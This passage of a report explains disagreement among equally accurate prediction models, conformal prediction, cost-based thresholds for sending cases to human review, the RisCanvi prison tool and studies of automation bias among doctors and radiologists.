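That does not show that the rest were equally good. The breast ultrasound test contained only 156 images. With one design, the best network misread 11 of them, yet the comparison could not distinguish it from a network that misread 27. McNemar's test is more sensitive because it uses the images on which two networks differ. By that test, with one design for abdominal scans, only 6 of the other 49 networks were indistinguishable from the best on the test images. The best of 50 probably owes part of its lead to luck, so this comparison may make the others look worse than they are. Still, every group had at least one other network that was indistinguishable from the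 best, so a developer's choice of one is still partly arbitrary.

How much that choice matters to patients depends on the task. The table compares the two extremes.

| | Blood cells (ConvNeXt design) | Breast ultrasound (EfficientNetB2 design) |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 11,959 | 546 |
| Average accuracy | 99.2% | 88.5% |
| Images on which at least one of 50 networks disagreed | 1.2% | 50% |
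| Images on which two networks drawn at random agreed | 99.6% | 89.4% |

The 50% figure includes every image on which at least one of the 50 networks gave a different result from the others. A patient whose hospital switched from one of these networks to another would have a much smaller chance of getting a different result, about 11%, but that is still high for a test that might lead to a biopsy.

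The true amount of disagreement could be larger, because Lockfisch and colleagues did not resample the training images, and Frohnapfel and colleagues found that sets of models trained on identical data miss conflicts. However, Frohnapfel and colleagues did not test image-reading networks of this kind, so the amount of missed disagreement is unknown.

A more accurate model can reduce disagreement between networks. Lockfisch and colleagues used the other 500 networks to compare a small design with one almost four times its size. The larger design was clearly more accurate on retinal scans and breast ultrasounds, and its networks also agreed more often on them. Agreement barely changed where accuracy barely changed. But even on the breast ultrasounds, the reported percentages imply that switching to the larger design made the networks unanimous on 34 of the 156 images and ended their unanimity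 on 14 others. A hospital that replaces its model should therefore check again which patients have firm predictions.

### Abstaining when models disagree

A hospital can also use disagreement to decide when the software should *abstain*, which means that it passes a case to a human instead of deciding it. Lockfisch and colleagues tested groups of two, five and ten networks that gave a diagnosis only when all members agreed. Larger groups answered fewer cases, but a higher proportion of their answers were correct.

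The answers also became modestly more stable in most settings. On retinal scans with the ResNet50 design, two single networks agreed on 94.6% of images. When a group of ten gave an answer, a second group of ten gave the same one 96.2% of the time. The largest gain in any setting was 2.6 percentage points, and agreement fell by more than two points with two designs for breast ultrasound. These numbers probably understate the benefit, because the second group sometimes abstained, neither confirming nor contradicting the first.

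Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that as few as five networks can substantially reduce arbitrary predictions. They did not test how doctors would handle the cases passed to them or whether patients would benefit.

### When all the models are wrong

Abstention based on disagreement cannot catch a mistake that every model makes, and such mistakes can be common. On the chest X-rays, even the best of the 50 EfficientNetB2 networks got 16.4% of its test answers wrong, yet two networks drawn at random agreed 97.3% of the time, so most of their errors must have been the same. A hospital that treated agreement as proof would have accepted those errors.

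Shared errors are especially likely when a rule leaves out something important about a person. Every model trained to predict medical costs would tend to give a low score to a very ill patient who rarely sees a doctor, however many times the developer resampled the records. Retraining the liver formula would not have helped Sarah Meredith. Every version would have counted only five years of survival, so her conflict ratio might have been zero. A low ratio therefore does not show that a prediction suits the person, though a high one is a good reason to doubt it.

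Agreement among models also doesn't make the outcome certain. Suppose 200 models all estimate a defendant's risk of missing court at 40%, and the threshold is 50%. All 200 predict that he will attend, so the conflict ratio is zero. At that risk, though, about 40 of every 100 defendants like him will miss court.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a single model's past errors to put a range around each new prediction. In an invented example, a hospital predicts how many days patients will stay after an operation and wants its ranges to contain the true length of stay at least 90% of the time.

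1. The hospital sets aside 19 past patients whose records it did not use to train the model.
2. It predicts each patient's stay and notes how many days the prediction was off. In order of size, the errors are 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 9.
3. It takes the 18th smallest error, which is five days.
4. It gives each new patient a range of five days either side of her prediction. A woman with a predicted stay of seven days gets a range of 2 to 12 days.

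The hospital chooses the 18th smallest error because a new patient will add a 20th. If she comes from the same population as the other 19, her error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. The chance that it is no larger than the 18th is therefore at least 18 in 20, or 90%. With *n* past patients, the hospital would take the error ranked 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

This works even if the model is poor, since larger errors produce wider ranges. But new patients must resemble the past ones. If the hospital opens a trauma unit or sells the model to another hospital, the guarantee no longer holds. The 90% is also an average over the possible sets of past patients. About one in twelve hospitals that used only 19 past patients would, by chance, get ranges that covered fewer than 80% of later patients. Using several hundred makes this very unlikely.

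Even with plenty of data, the guarantee applies to patients as a whole. Suppose the hospital treats 1,000 people, 100 of whom have kidney disease and recover less predictably. The ranges are right for 855 of the 900 other patients and for 45 of the 100 with kidney disease. In total, 900 of the 1,000 ranges are right, which meets the 90% guarantee. But ranges for patients with kidney disease are right only 45% of the time, and the hospital may tell a woman with the disease in good faith that hers is 90% reliable.

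The hospital could repeat the four steps using only past patients with kidney disease. Her range would probably be wider, but the 90% guarantee would then apply to patients with kidney disease. The hospital needs at least nine such patients to produce a usable range with that guarantee. If she also has a rare blood disorder, the hospital may not have nine past patients with both conditions. A guarantee for her alone would require either past patients identical to her or an assumption about how far other patients' errors apply to her, which is the reference class problem again.

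For a yes-or-no outcome, the method produces a list of possible answers. Suppose past errors show that the list should include any answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If a patient has a 20% risk of returning to hospital, her list contains only "no". If her risk is 40%, the list contains both "yes" and "no", so the prediction cannot settle her case and a person should review it.

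A system can meet its guarantee and still miss every case of a rare outcome. If 5% of patients have cancer, telling everyone "no cancer" is correct for 95% of them, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. Developers can fix this by setting the cut-off for the answer "cancer" using only past patients who had it, so that the guarantee applies to cancer patients separately. Buyers should ask which people and which outcomes the advertised percentage applies to.

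### Whether one person's risk has a margin of error

The hospital will eventually observe a patient's length of stay, but nobody ever observes a person's 35% risk of violence, only whether he is violent. Researchers have argued since 2007 about whether such a figure can have a margin of error for one person.

In *Authors' reply*, Hart, Michie and Cooke (2007) noted that people use formulas built from group data to make life-and-death decisions about individuals, and asked how precisely these formulas estimate individual risk. One of their main examples was the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories by score. Its data covered 618 violent offenders, about 31% of whom committed another violent act. The largest category contained 116 people, 35% of whom reoffended.

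Hart and colleagues used a standard formula for the margin of error of a proportion. With *p* as the proportion, *n* as the number of people and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

The interval for the group, where *n* is 116, runs from 27% to 44%. To calculate an interval for an individual, they set *n* to 1, which gave 3% to 91%. The individual intervals were similarly wide for all nine categories, and they concluded that the results were "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

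Imrey and Dawid (2015), in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*, reject the statistical argument as seriously mistaken but take no position on whether courts should use such instruments. They point out that the same reasoning would count against medical prognosis, insurance and oil exploration.

They distinguish a *confidence interval*, which puts limits on a fixed quantity such as the reoffending rate in a population, from a *prediction interval*, which puts limits on something not yet observed, such as what one offender will do. The range from 3% to 91% is neither, because its formula was used with the wrong value of *n*. In that formula, *n* is the number of people whose behaviour produced the 35%, which was 116. Setting it to 1 treats 35% as the reoffending rate in a sample of one person, where the rate could only be 0% or 100%. A true prediction interval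 for one offender would be no more useful, because he will either reoffend or not, and at a risk of 35% a 95% interval has to include both outcomes. That would be true even if the 35% were known exactly, just as knowing that a fair die shows a six one time in six doesn't let anyone predict the next throw.

Hart and colleagues also argued that the nine categories were effectively only three, because the group intervals of neighbouring categories overlapped. Overlap is a weak test of whether two categories differ. The intervals for the fifth and seventh categories just touch at 44%, but the reoffending rates in those categories were 35% and 55%, and chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Lockfisch and colleagues relied on overlapping intervals for their main comparison of networks and acknowledge the same weakness.

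Hart and colleagues were still right that the narrow group interval is not a range for each member's risk. Imrey and Dawid define the group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, which nobody can observe. All 116 people in the largest category might have had a 35% risk, or half might have had a 5% risk and the other half 65%. About 41 of them would be expected to reoffend in either case, and since each person has only one outcome, nobody could tell from the records which description was true. The interval from 27% to 44% shows how precisely the average is estimated, but does not limit how far one offender's risk may be from that average.

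Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, doubts that a person has one true risk that better statistics could uncover. He examines several theories of probability and finds that, even in the approach most favourable to individual risks, they depend on a specified set of information and are usually impossible to compute. He still thinks the idea of individual risk can be useful in practice if people know its pitfalls.

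One of his examples is a computer program that might estimate a person's chance of committing a violent act at 26 percent, with a range of 20 to 32 percent. The safer reading is that people with the same recorded facts commit violence at a rate within that range, but a judge could take it to mean that the person's own risk lies there. A report to a court should state the safer reading and list the recorded facts, so that the defence can argue that an omitted fact matters.

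### How far an estimate depends on the sample

On that reading, a margin of error for one person's estimate makes sense. It describes how much the estimate for people with her recorded facts would have changed if the developer had collected a different sample. The medical statisticians Richard Riley and Gary Collins have studied this instability in clinical models. Lockfisch and colleagues report that Riley and Collins proposed bootstrapping to deal with it and recommended in 2023 that developers train at least 200 models.

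Suppose a model gives two women with ovarian tumours risks of 12% and 30%, and surgery is recommended at 10% or above. The developer retrains the model on 200 resampled sets of records and finds the following (the figures are invented).

| | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 12% | 30% |
| Range covering 190 of the 200 estimates | 4% to 27% | 21% to 40% |
| Models that put her below 10% | 80 | 0 |
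| Conflict ratio | 0.40 | 0 |

Both estimates are imprecise, but this affects only the first woman's recommendation. Her doctor should tell her that the model's result is inconclusive and should look for further evidence, such as another scan. The second woman's recommendation is firm, although a 30% risk still means that her tumour is probably harmless. Neither range accounts for facts missing from the records.

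Lockfisch and colleagues argue that training 200 large neural networks takes too much computation and that resampling can hurt accuracy when a condition is rare. A bootstrap sample the same size as the original leaves out about 37% of the cases, so a condition that appears once in the records is missing from the training data of more than a third of the models. They prefer to train each network on all the data and vary the random elements of training.

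Training every version of a model on all the data may be the better way to get accurate predictions, but leaving cases out shows how much a prediction depends on them. If a patient's prediction changes whenever one particular earlier patient is left out, her doctor should know that it depends on that person. Retraining a simple risk formula 200 times takes little computing, so its developer has no good reason to skip the test. For a large image-reading network, training only five or ten versions takes less computing and will catch some unstable predictions but miss others.

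### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes special duties on the *providers* that develop high-risk systems and the *deployers* that use them. The Act classes many systems used in medicine, employment and public services as high-risk. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that the Act requires providers to report performance for specific individuals as well as for whole datasets, and that conflict ratios are one way to do so.

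Their case rests on two provisions, and they omit the words "or groups of persons" when quoting both. Article 13(3)(b)(v) concerns the instructions that a provider gives to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13*, which gives the text as of July 2026, requires these to cover how well the system performs for the "specific persons or groups of persons" it is meant for, but only "when appropriate". Annex IV(3) concerns the technical documentation, for which the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons". It does not repeat "when appropriate" there, but the whole annex applies only "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

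The claim looks too strong once the missing words are restored. A provider that reports accuracy separately for men and women and for several age groups can reasonably say it has covered groups of persons, which may be enough given the word "or". Providers also rarely know whom a deployer will assess, as Frohnapfel and colleagues acknowledge.

The words "specific persons" presumably still have some meaning when a system makes many predictions about one person. A device that predicts a diabetic patient's blood sugar every few minutes makes thousands of predictions about her, so a provider can measure how accurate it is for her. A benefits agency usually decides a claim once, and a single decision, right or wrong, does not give a rate of accuracy for the claimant. A conflict ratio would not supply that rate, because it measures agreement between models, and they may all be wrong.

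A better argument rests on the purpose of Article 13, which is to let deployers interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. A caseworker can hardly do that without knowing that 70 of 200 comparable models would have decided the claim the other way. A court might accept this argument, but these duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest (Council of the EU, 2026). The technical standards detailing them may not cover individual predictions at all. An agency that wants a conflict ratio for each claimant should therefore require it in the purchase contract, along with the tolerance and the way the provider must vary the training data.

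## Choosing which cases a person must decide

An agency that has a conflict ratio for every claimant still has to decide which claims its staff should read. Staff need to read some claims to correct mistakes, but reading them all would be slow and expensive. The agency can choose by comparing the harm that each kind of mistake does with the cost of a review.

### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a benefits agency has a calibrated score for each claimant, the probability *p* that she is ineligible, and must decide whether to stop her payments. Stopping them for an eligible person is a false positive, with a cost of C_FP. Paying an ineligible person is a false negative, with a cost of C_FN. Across many claimants with the same score, stopping payments costs (1 − *p*) × C_FP on average and continuing them costs *p* × C_FN. Stopping does less harm when

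*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. If wrongly stopping a payment is as bad as wrongly continuing one, the threshold is 0.50. If wrongly stopping it is four times as bad, the threshold is 4/5, or 0.80.

Doctors reason in much the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*, they may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

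By the same formula, anyone who acts at a threshold *t* is in effect judging a false negative to be (1 − *t*)/*t* times as bad as a false positive. The 10% threshold for operating on an ovarian tumour therefore makes sense only if a missed cancer is about nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

### The review band

The agency can also have someone investigate before it acts. Suppose a wrongly stopped payment costs 4, a wrongly continued one costs 1, and a review costs 0.3 and always finds the right answer. Continuing the payments costs *p* on average, so a review costs less when *p* is above 0.30. Stopping them costs 4(1 − *p*), so a review costs less when *p* is below 0.925. The agency should therefore continue payments automatically when *p* is below 0.30, stop them automatically when it is above 0.925, and send the cases in between to a reviewer.

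Review helps most at a score of 0.80, the old threshold. Either automatic decision would have an average loss of 0.8 at that score, and review reduces that loss by 0.5.

Medicine has a similar band of probabilities, in which a doctor orders a laboratory test instead of sending the case to a reviewer. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) explains that a doctor should order a test only if the result could change the treatment. It cites a South African study of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For stable hospital patients, the test was useful when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97%. For unstable patients, the band was 0.08% to 23%, above which the doctor should start treatment without testing.

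A band of cases for human review can be much narrower if its only purpose is to catch imprecise estimates. In 2023 nearly 30% of kidneys recovered from deceased American donors never reached a patient. The organisations that place kidneys normally offer them to patients in a fixed order, and an organ can deteriorate while one hospital after another refuses it. Going outside the order may save the kidney but bypasses people with higher priority. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) counted a needless bypass as half as bad as keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order. With that weighting, a kidney should be offered in the normal order if it has at least a two-thirds chance of acceptance within the first 100 offers.

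The system acts only when the whole confidence interval around that chance is above or below two-thirds. It decided 93.5% of 21,574 test kidneys and deferred the other 6.5%. In the study, a more complex model decided those, rather than a person. A kidney with a precisely estimated 70% chance stays in the queue without review, which is reasonable because no reviewer can know in advance who will accept it. But a benefits reviewer can find out whether a claimant is eligible, so a claimant with a precisely estimated 70% risk is still worth investigating.

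### When reviewers make mistakes

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, add the reviewer's own mistakes to the cost of a review. If reviewers are wrong in a share *e* of cases, whatever the true answer, then with the costs above a review costs

0.3 + *e* × [*p* + 4(1 − *p*)].

The band narrows quickly as *e* rises.

| Reviewers' error rate | Scores worth reviewing |
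|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 to 0.925 |
| 5% | 0.43 to 0.91 |
| 10% | 0.54 to 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.69 to 0.85 |
| above 31% | none |

The lower edge moves more because most people there are eligible, so a reviewer's mistake usually stops a payment someone is entitled to. The reviewer error rate at which reviews stop saving money depends on the costs and the model. In the setting studied in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), it was about 18%.

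If the aim is to get more cases right, reviewers must be more accurate than the model on the cases they receive. Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated reviewers and predictions of river temperature. Review improved accuracy only when the reviewers were right at least about 93% of the time, which is a high standard for difficult cases.

These calculations depend on reviewers judging cases independently. A reviewer who usually copies the score adds cost and corrects few errors. The calculations also work better for decisions about existing facts than for predictions. No judge can know whether a defendant will offend, and most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Sending a judge every defendant with a middling score is useful only if she can get information the model lacks.

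### When there are too few reviewers

Suppose 300 claims a week fall in the band but staff can review only 100. Yu and colleagues show that the agency should rank claims by how much a review is expected to save, then work down the list until staff run out of time. With a perfect reviewer and the costs above, a review saves 0.5 at a score of 0.80, 0.2 at 0.50 and 0.1 at 0.90. An agency that started with the highest scores would spend time on claims where a review is less likely to change the decision. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues similarly that priority should depend on how likely an answer is to be wrong, how much harm it would do, whether a reviewer could fix it and what the review costs.

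If the hundredth case saves 0.3 beyond the cost of reviewing it, the band has shrunk to scores between 0.60 and 0.85, as if each review cost 0.6. One more review would save almost as much, which is a good argument for hiring another reviewer.

A small change in a threshold can also sharply change how many cases go to review. In medical imaging, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) reports that such changes sometimes sent every case to review. An agency should therefore count how many past cases would have fallen in its band before adopting it. It should also expect to adjust the band when queues grow, because *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) points out that the burden of referring a case depends on how busy reviewers are.

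A claimant with a score of 0.90 should have had a review, but she loses her payments automatically because the agency has too few staff. The agency could keep paying her until a reviewer is free. This would cost it some money, but only for the length of the wait, and she would not lose income because of a staff shortage she did not cause.

### Who sets the costs

The costs 4, 1 and 0.3 are invented. Data alone can't determine the right values, because setting them means weighing an eligible person's lost income against public money and staff time. Adding them also assumes that savings for taxpayers can make up for harm to a claimant, which many people would reject if the harm were severe.

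Even experts in one field disagree widely. De Rooij and colleagues report that calculations from the harms of tuberculosis and its treatment put the threshold for treating at about 2% to 3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20% to 50%. By the backward formula, the calculations imply that an untreated case is 32 to 49 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment, while the doctors' answers imply that it is one to four times as bad. Doctors may give more weight to harm they cause than to harm they fail to prevent. In a Rwandan study, the calculated threshold rose from 2.8% to 11.9% when cost and regret were included. A hospital that adopted the lower number would be rejecting a moral view that many of its doctors hold, and should say so openly.

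If nobody decides how bad each kind of mistake is, the developer may leave the threshold at 50%, which treats both as equally bad. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of a Catalan prison tool, advises against setting thresholds on algorithmic grounds alone, because the choice requires thorough knowledge of how staff use the tool.

For a public decision, the legislature or the head of the agency should set the ratio and publish it, along with the results that other plausible ratios would give. If a wrongly stopped payment were given a weight of 2 instead of 4, the upper edge of the band would fall from 0.925 to 0.85. In medicine, the patient can often set the ratio. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the threshold varies with the weight that clinicians and informed patients give to risks and benefits, and that there is no agreed method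 for determining it.

### The confident error

A review band uses the same score to make decisions and to choose which decisions to check. If the score is badly wrong about someone, the decision can be wrong and also go unchecked. Suppose a defendant scores 0.95 because she missed two hearings, and the file does not record that she was in hospital. With the figures above, her score is outside the band, so nobody would ask her why she missed them. A man with a score of 0.60 would get a full review even if his circumstances were ordinary.

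Researchers call such mistakes unknown unknowns. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) explains that they can result from systematic gaps in the training data and that a model's confidence usually doesn't reveal them. Language models have a related weakness. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, four older models gave 88% to 94% of their wrong answers with high stated confidence, so a reviewer who read only the low-confidence answers would have missed them.

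A more elaborate measure of uncertainty may not help. Yu and colleagues combined six kinds of signal, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. The combination was slightly better than plain confidence at ranking which predictions were wrong, but it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for plain confidence, and cost more overall. Under the costs they used, the system had to recognise risks as small as 1%, which is hard to learn from about 1,200 examples.

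### Other reasons to send a case to a person

An agency that wants to catch confident errors needs triggers that do not depend on the score.

| Trigger | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences | Mistakes that would do the most harm | Smaller harms to many people |
| Missing or contradictory data | Scores based on guesses | Relevant facts the form never asked for |
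| Unusual case | People unlike those in the training data | Ordinary-looking files with an unrecorded exception |
| Request by the person | Facts that only she knows | People who are too ill, frightened or badly informed to ask |
| Random selection | Any kind of mistake | Most individual mistakes |

The formula can account for severity by giving each person's possible harms their own values. If losing a benefit would make a family homeless, the agency might set the harm of a wrongful stop at 19 instead of 4, which raises the upper edge of the band from 0.925 to 0.984. At still higher values, nearly everyone goes to a reviewer, so it is simpler to forbid automatic decisions for anybody who would lose their home.

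Checks for missing or contradictory data take little effort. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) applied simple hand-written checks to video recognition software and found errors that the software had made with confidence as high as the 94th percentile. A hospital could use a similar check to send a patient to a doctor whenever the software has estimated a missing blood result that the decision depends on.

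Software can detect unusual cases by measuring how far a person's data lie from the training data. When Yu and colleagues moved their river model to ten new measuring stations, this check flagged every case. Reviewing every case gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers never made mistakes and were unlimited in number. The prediction for an unusual record may also still be correct. If an agency always sends unusual cases to a human reviewer, people with uncommon lives may wait longer for every decision.

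A request from the person affected is probably the best trigger for reviewing a poorly fitted decision, because she often knows the fact that the agency is missing. The defendant who was in hospital could explain this in a sentence. She should get a review by asking for one, without first having to prove that the score is wrong. There is little direct evidence on how many mistakes requests would catch, and people with time and good advice will make more requests. Requests therefore work best alongside a trigger that does not depend on the person, such as severity.

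Random selection finds few mistakes per hour of work, but it is the only trigger in the table that can measure how often confident decisions are wrong.

An organisation can also review the rules themselves. Pollack and colleagues had a GPT-6-based agent compare 113 of their system's rules with medical research, looking for past practice that newer evidence contradicts. Correcting one bad rule could fix the decision for every kidney it covers, however confident the model was. But the exercise was exploratory, and the agent chose the research papers and developed the criteria for judging the rules.

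### Automating only favourable decisions

A simpler safeguard is to let software grant benefits or release defendants but never refuse or detain anyone. In the benefits example, payments would still continue automatically below 0.30, but a reviewer would decide every case above that, including those above 0.925.

Suppose 50 of every 1,000 claimants score above 0.925, and 95% of them are ineligible. Reviewing all 50 costs 15 units. Stopping their payments automatically would wrong 2.5 people on average, at a cost of 10 units, so the reviews cost 5 units more than they save. But if only 85% are ineligible, automatic decisions would wrong 7.5 people at a cost of 30 units, and the reviews would save a net 15 units. With a perfect reviewer, the reviews save more than they cost if fewer than 92.5% of these people are ineligible. Reviewing them all therefore adds little cost when the scores are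 accurate, and it protects against confident errors that the agency cannot detect from the scores alone.

Reviewers must still be willing to disagree with the software. People who see only flagged claimants may come to assume that every flag is right. The way a system refers a case can also affect a reviewer's judgment. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites research by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than they did with no model.

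Automatic approvals also need some checking. Dishonest claimants may learn which answers keep their score low, and honest ones may face large repayment demands if the agency discovers its mistake years later. Checking a small random sample of approvals would help detect both problems.

The safeguard requires a decision that clearly favours the person and takes nothing from anyone else in the same position. Continuing a benefit usually qualifies. Leaving a kidney in the queue does not qualify, because it protects the patients at the top of the list but may waste an organ that would have helped someone further down.

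### RisCanvi and the lowest-risk policy

An institution can also resolve doubtful cases in the person's favour without a review. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tests this idea on RisCanvi, a tool Catalan prisons have used since 2009. RisCanvi uses 43 facts about a prisoner, such as age at first offence and response to treatment, to rate the risk of their returning to prison for a new crime as low, medium or high. Staff consider this rating in evaluations that inform decisions about parole and prison conditions.

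Singh and Castillo collected records of 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019 and built 78 simple scoring models with comparable accuracy and similar differences in error rates between groups. They tested the models on 1,881 people released in 2019, whose next five years were known. On average, two models agreed on 91% of people. All 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people, and most of the rest were close to the threshold.

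Their *lowest-risk policy* gives each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the 78 models assigns, so one model that predicts he will not reoffend is enough to clear him. Singh and Castillo base this on *favor rei*, the legal principle that doubt should benefit the accused. A prisoner usually cannot see how a score works or show that an equally good model would have cleared him. They describe the policy as a built-in appeal that gives him the same result as a successful objection.

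About 545 of the 1,881 people reoffended and 1,336 did not. The table shows the reported error rates as approximate numbers of people. Its last three columns add up the harm under different views of which mistake is worse, counting the less serious mistake as 1.

| | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Harm if a wrong flag is 4 times as bad | Harm if a miss is twice as bad | Harm if a miss is 4 times as bad |
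|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging nobody | 0 | 545 | 545 | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| RisCanvi as used now | 70 | 460 | 740 | 990 | 1,910 |
| One new model, on average | 570 | 90 | 2,370 | 750 | 930 |
| Lowest-risk policy | 370 | 170 | 1,650 | 710 | 1,050 |

The lowest-risk policy is lenient only compared with the new models. It wrongly flags about 200 fewer people than one of them does, and misses about 80 more who reoffend. It wrongly flags about 300 more people than the tool in use, and misses about 290 fewer who reoffend. A prisoner who would not reoffend is roughly five times as likely to be flagged under this policy as he is now.

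The current tool and the lowest-risk policy produce almost the same number of errors, about 530 and 540, so the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse. Of the four options, the lowest-risk policy does the least harm only if a miss is between about 1 and 2.5 times as bad as a wrong flag. That condition is hard to reconcile with *favor rei*, because people who accept the principle usually think that punishing someone wrongly is the worse mistake. If a wrong flag is four times as bad as a miss, flagging nobody would do the least harm.

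These totals simplify the effect of a flag. Staff can overrule RisCanvi, so a high score does not always keep someone in prison. But the score can hurt the prisoner even after staff have overruled it. Singh and Castillo cite reports that prosecutors opposed parole by quoting high scores that evaluation teams had already lowered, with reasons.

The current tool misses many people who reoffend, partly because its predictions are weak and partly because of where its threshold is set. Dribia Data Research found similar error rates in a smaller set of records and noted that the thresholds keep wrong flags low by allowing more misses. It estimated that a newer model could correctly identify 10 to 20 percentage points more of the people who reoffend without raising the rate of wrong flags. If that held for the 2019 releases, there would be roughly 55 to 110 fewer misses and no more wrong flags,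 which would be an improvement however the two errors are weighed. Better risk factors might also help. Two academics urged the government to improve them and not only move the threshold, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara.

It is also unclear how much of the policy's success comes from using many models. Singh and Castillo compared it with combining the models, choosing one at random and taking the highest risk, but not with a stricter threshold on a single model, which might produce much the same trade-off. Their training data included people from 2015 to 2018 who had reoffended but not those who hadn't, because five years had not yet passed for all of them. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were reoffenders, compared with 29% of the test cases. Singh and Castillo give this as one reason the policy worked well, and argue that any model built from recent releases would have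 the same gap, but a prison service should still try correcting for it directly.

Adding a model can lower someone's score but never raise it, so a developer who keeps searching for models will clear more people. An institution that adopts the policy has to fix the pool of models and the permitted loss of accuracy in advance, then check how many reoffenders the policy misses.

### Why the policy may not suit medicine

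A low risk score usually helps a prisoner, but it can deny a patient treatment. The woman described earlier had an ovarian tumour with an estimated 12% risk of being cancerous. Under the lowest-risk policy, a low estimate from one model would be enough to cancel her operation, even though the estimates from 120 of the 200 retrained models supported operating. If she had cancer, a policy meant to give her the benefit of the doubt would deny her an operation she needed.

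Using the highest risk instead would send many women with harmless tumours to surgery. Both mistakes harm the patient, so neither answer is automatically the lenient one. The better choice depends on how ill she is and which mistake she fears more. When models disagree about her, her doctor can order another scan and discuss the result with her.

Scarcity is another difficulty. A programme that gives very ill patients a dedicated nurse could resolve doubt in the patient's favour by offering a place to anyone whom at least one good model ranks among the sickest. But more patients would then qualify than there are nurses, and someone would still have to choose between them.

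## Making human review able to change the outcome

Sending a doubtful case to a person helps only if she can tell when the system is wrong. Suppose software refuses 1,000 benefit claims, 100 of them wrongly, and a reviewer reads every one. She catches 30% of the wrong refusals but also overturns 2% of the 900 correct ones. She has corrected 30 mistakes and made 18 new ones, so the number of wrong decisions falls only from 100 to 88.

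If a wrongful refusal is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, her work looks better, because the harm falls from 400 units to 298. But the gain in accuracy would disappear if she overturned just 5% of the correct refusals, because that would create 45 new mistakes and bring the total number of mistakes to 115.

*Undue reliance* means accepting a wrong output, as she did 70 times, and *undue rejection* means overturning a correct one, as she did 18 times. Measures to reduce one can increase the other. If a manager tells reviewers to distrust the software, they will probably uphold fewer wrong refusals but overturn more correct ones.

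Some undue reliance comes from *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a system's output even when one's own information should lead one to depart from it. Suppose a claimant lost her benefit for missing an appointment, and a hospital letter in her file explains why she missed it. A reviewer who reads the letter but still upholds the decision because the software is usually right shows automation bias. If the letter never reached the file, even the most alert reviewer would make the same mistake. *Meaningful human review* therefore means review by someone who has the information, time and authority to change the outcome, and who sometimes changes it.

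### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure undue reliance by giving people deliberately wrong advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol for such a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

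Doctors offered the original recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the altered ones averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The score covers all six cases, so if the whole loss came from the three altered ones, it was about 28 points in each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice may have been larger.

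Every doctor in the trial had access to ChatGPT, so the results do not show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did compare performance with a baseline. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

An average can hide this harm. Suppose doctors are right 70% of the time unaided, 90% of the time with correct advice and 40% of the time with wrong advice. The advice then raises their overall accuracy whenever it is right in more than 60% of cases. A hospital with a tool that is right 85% of the time would see a clear improvement, but the patients the tool misjudges, whom the review was supposed to protect, would be much worse off.

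Experience helps reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
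|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

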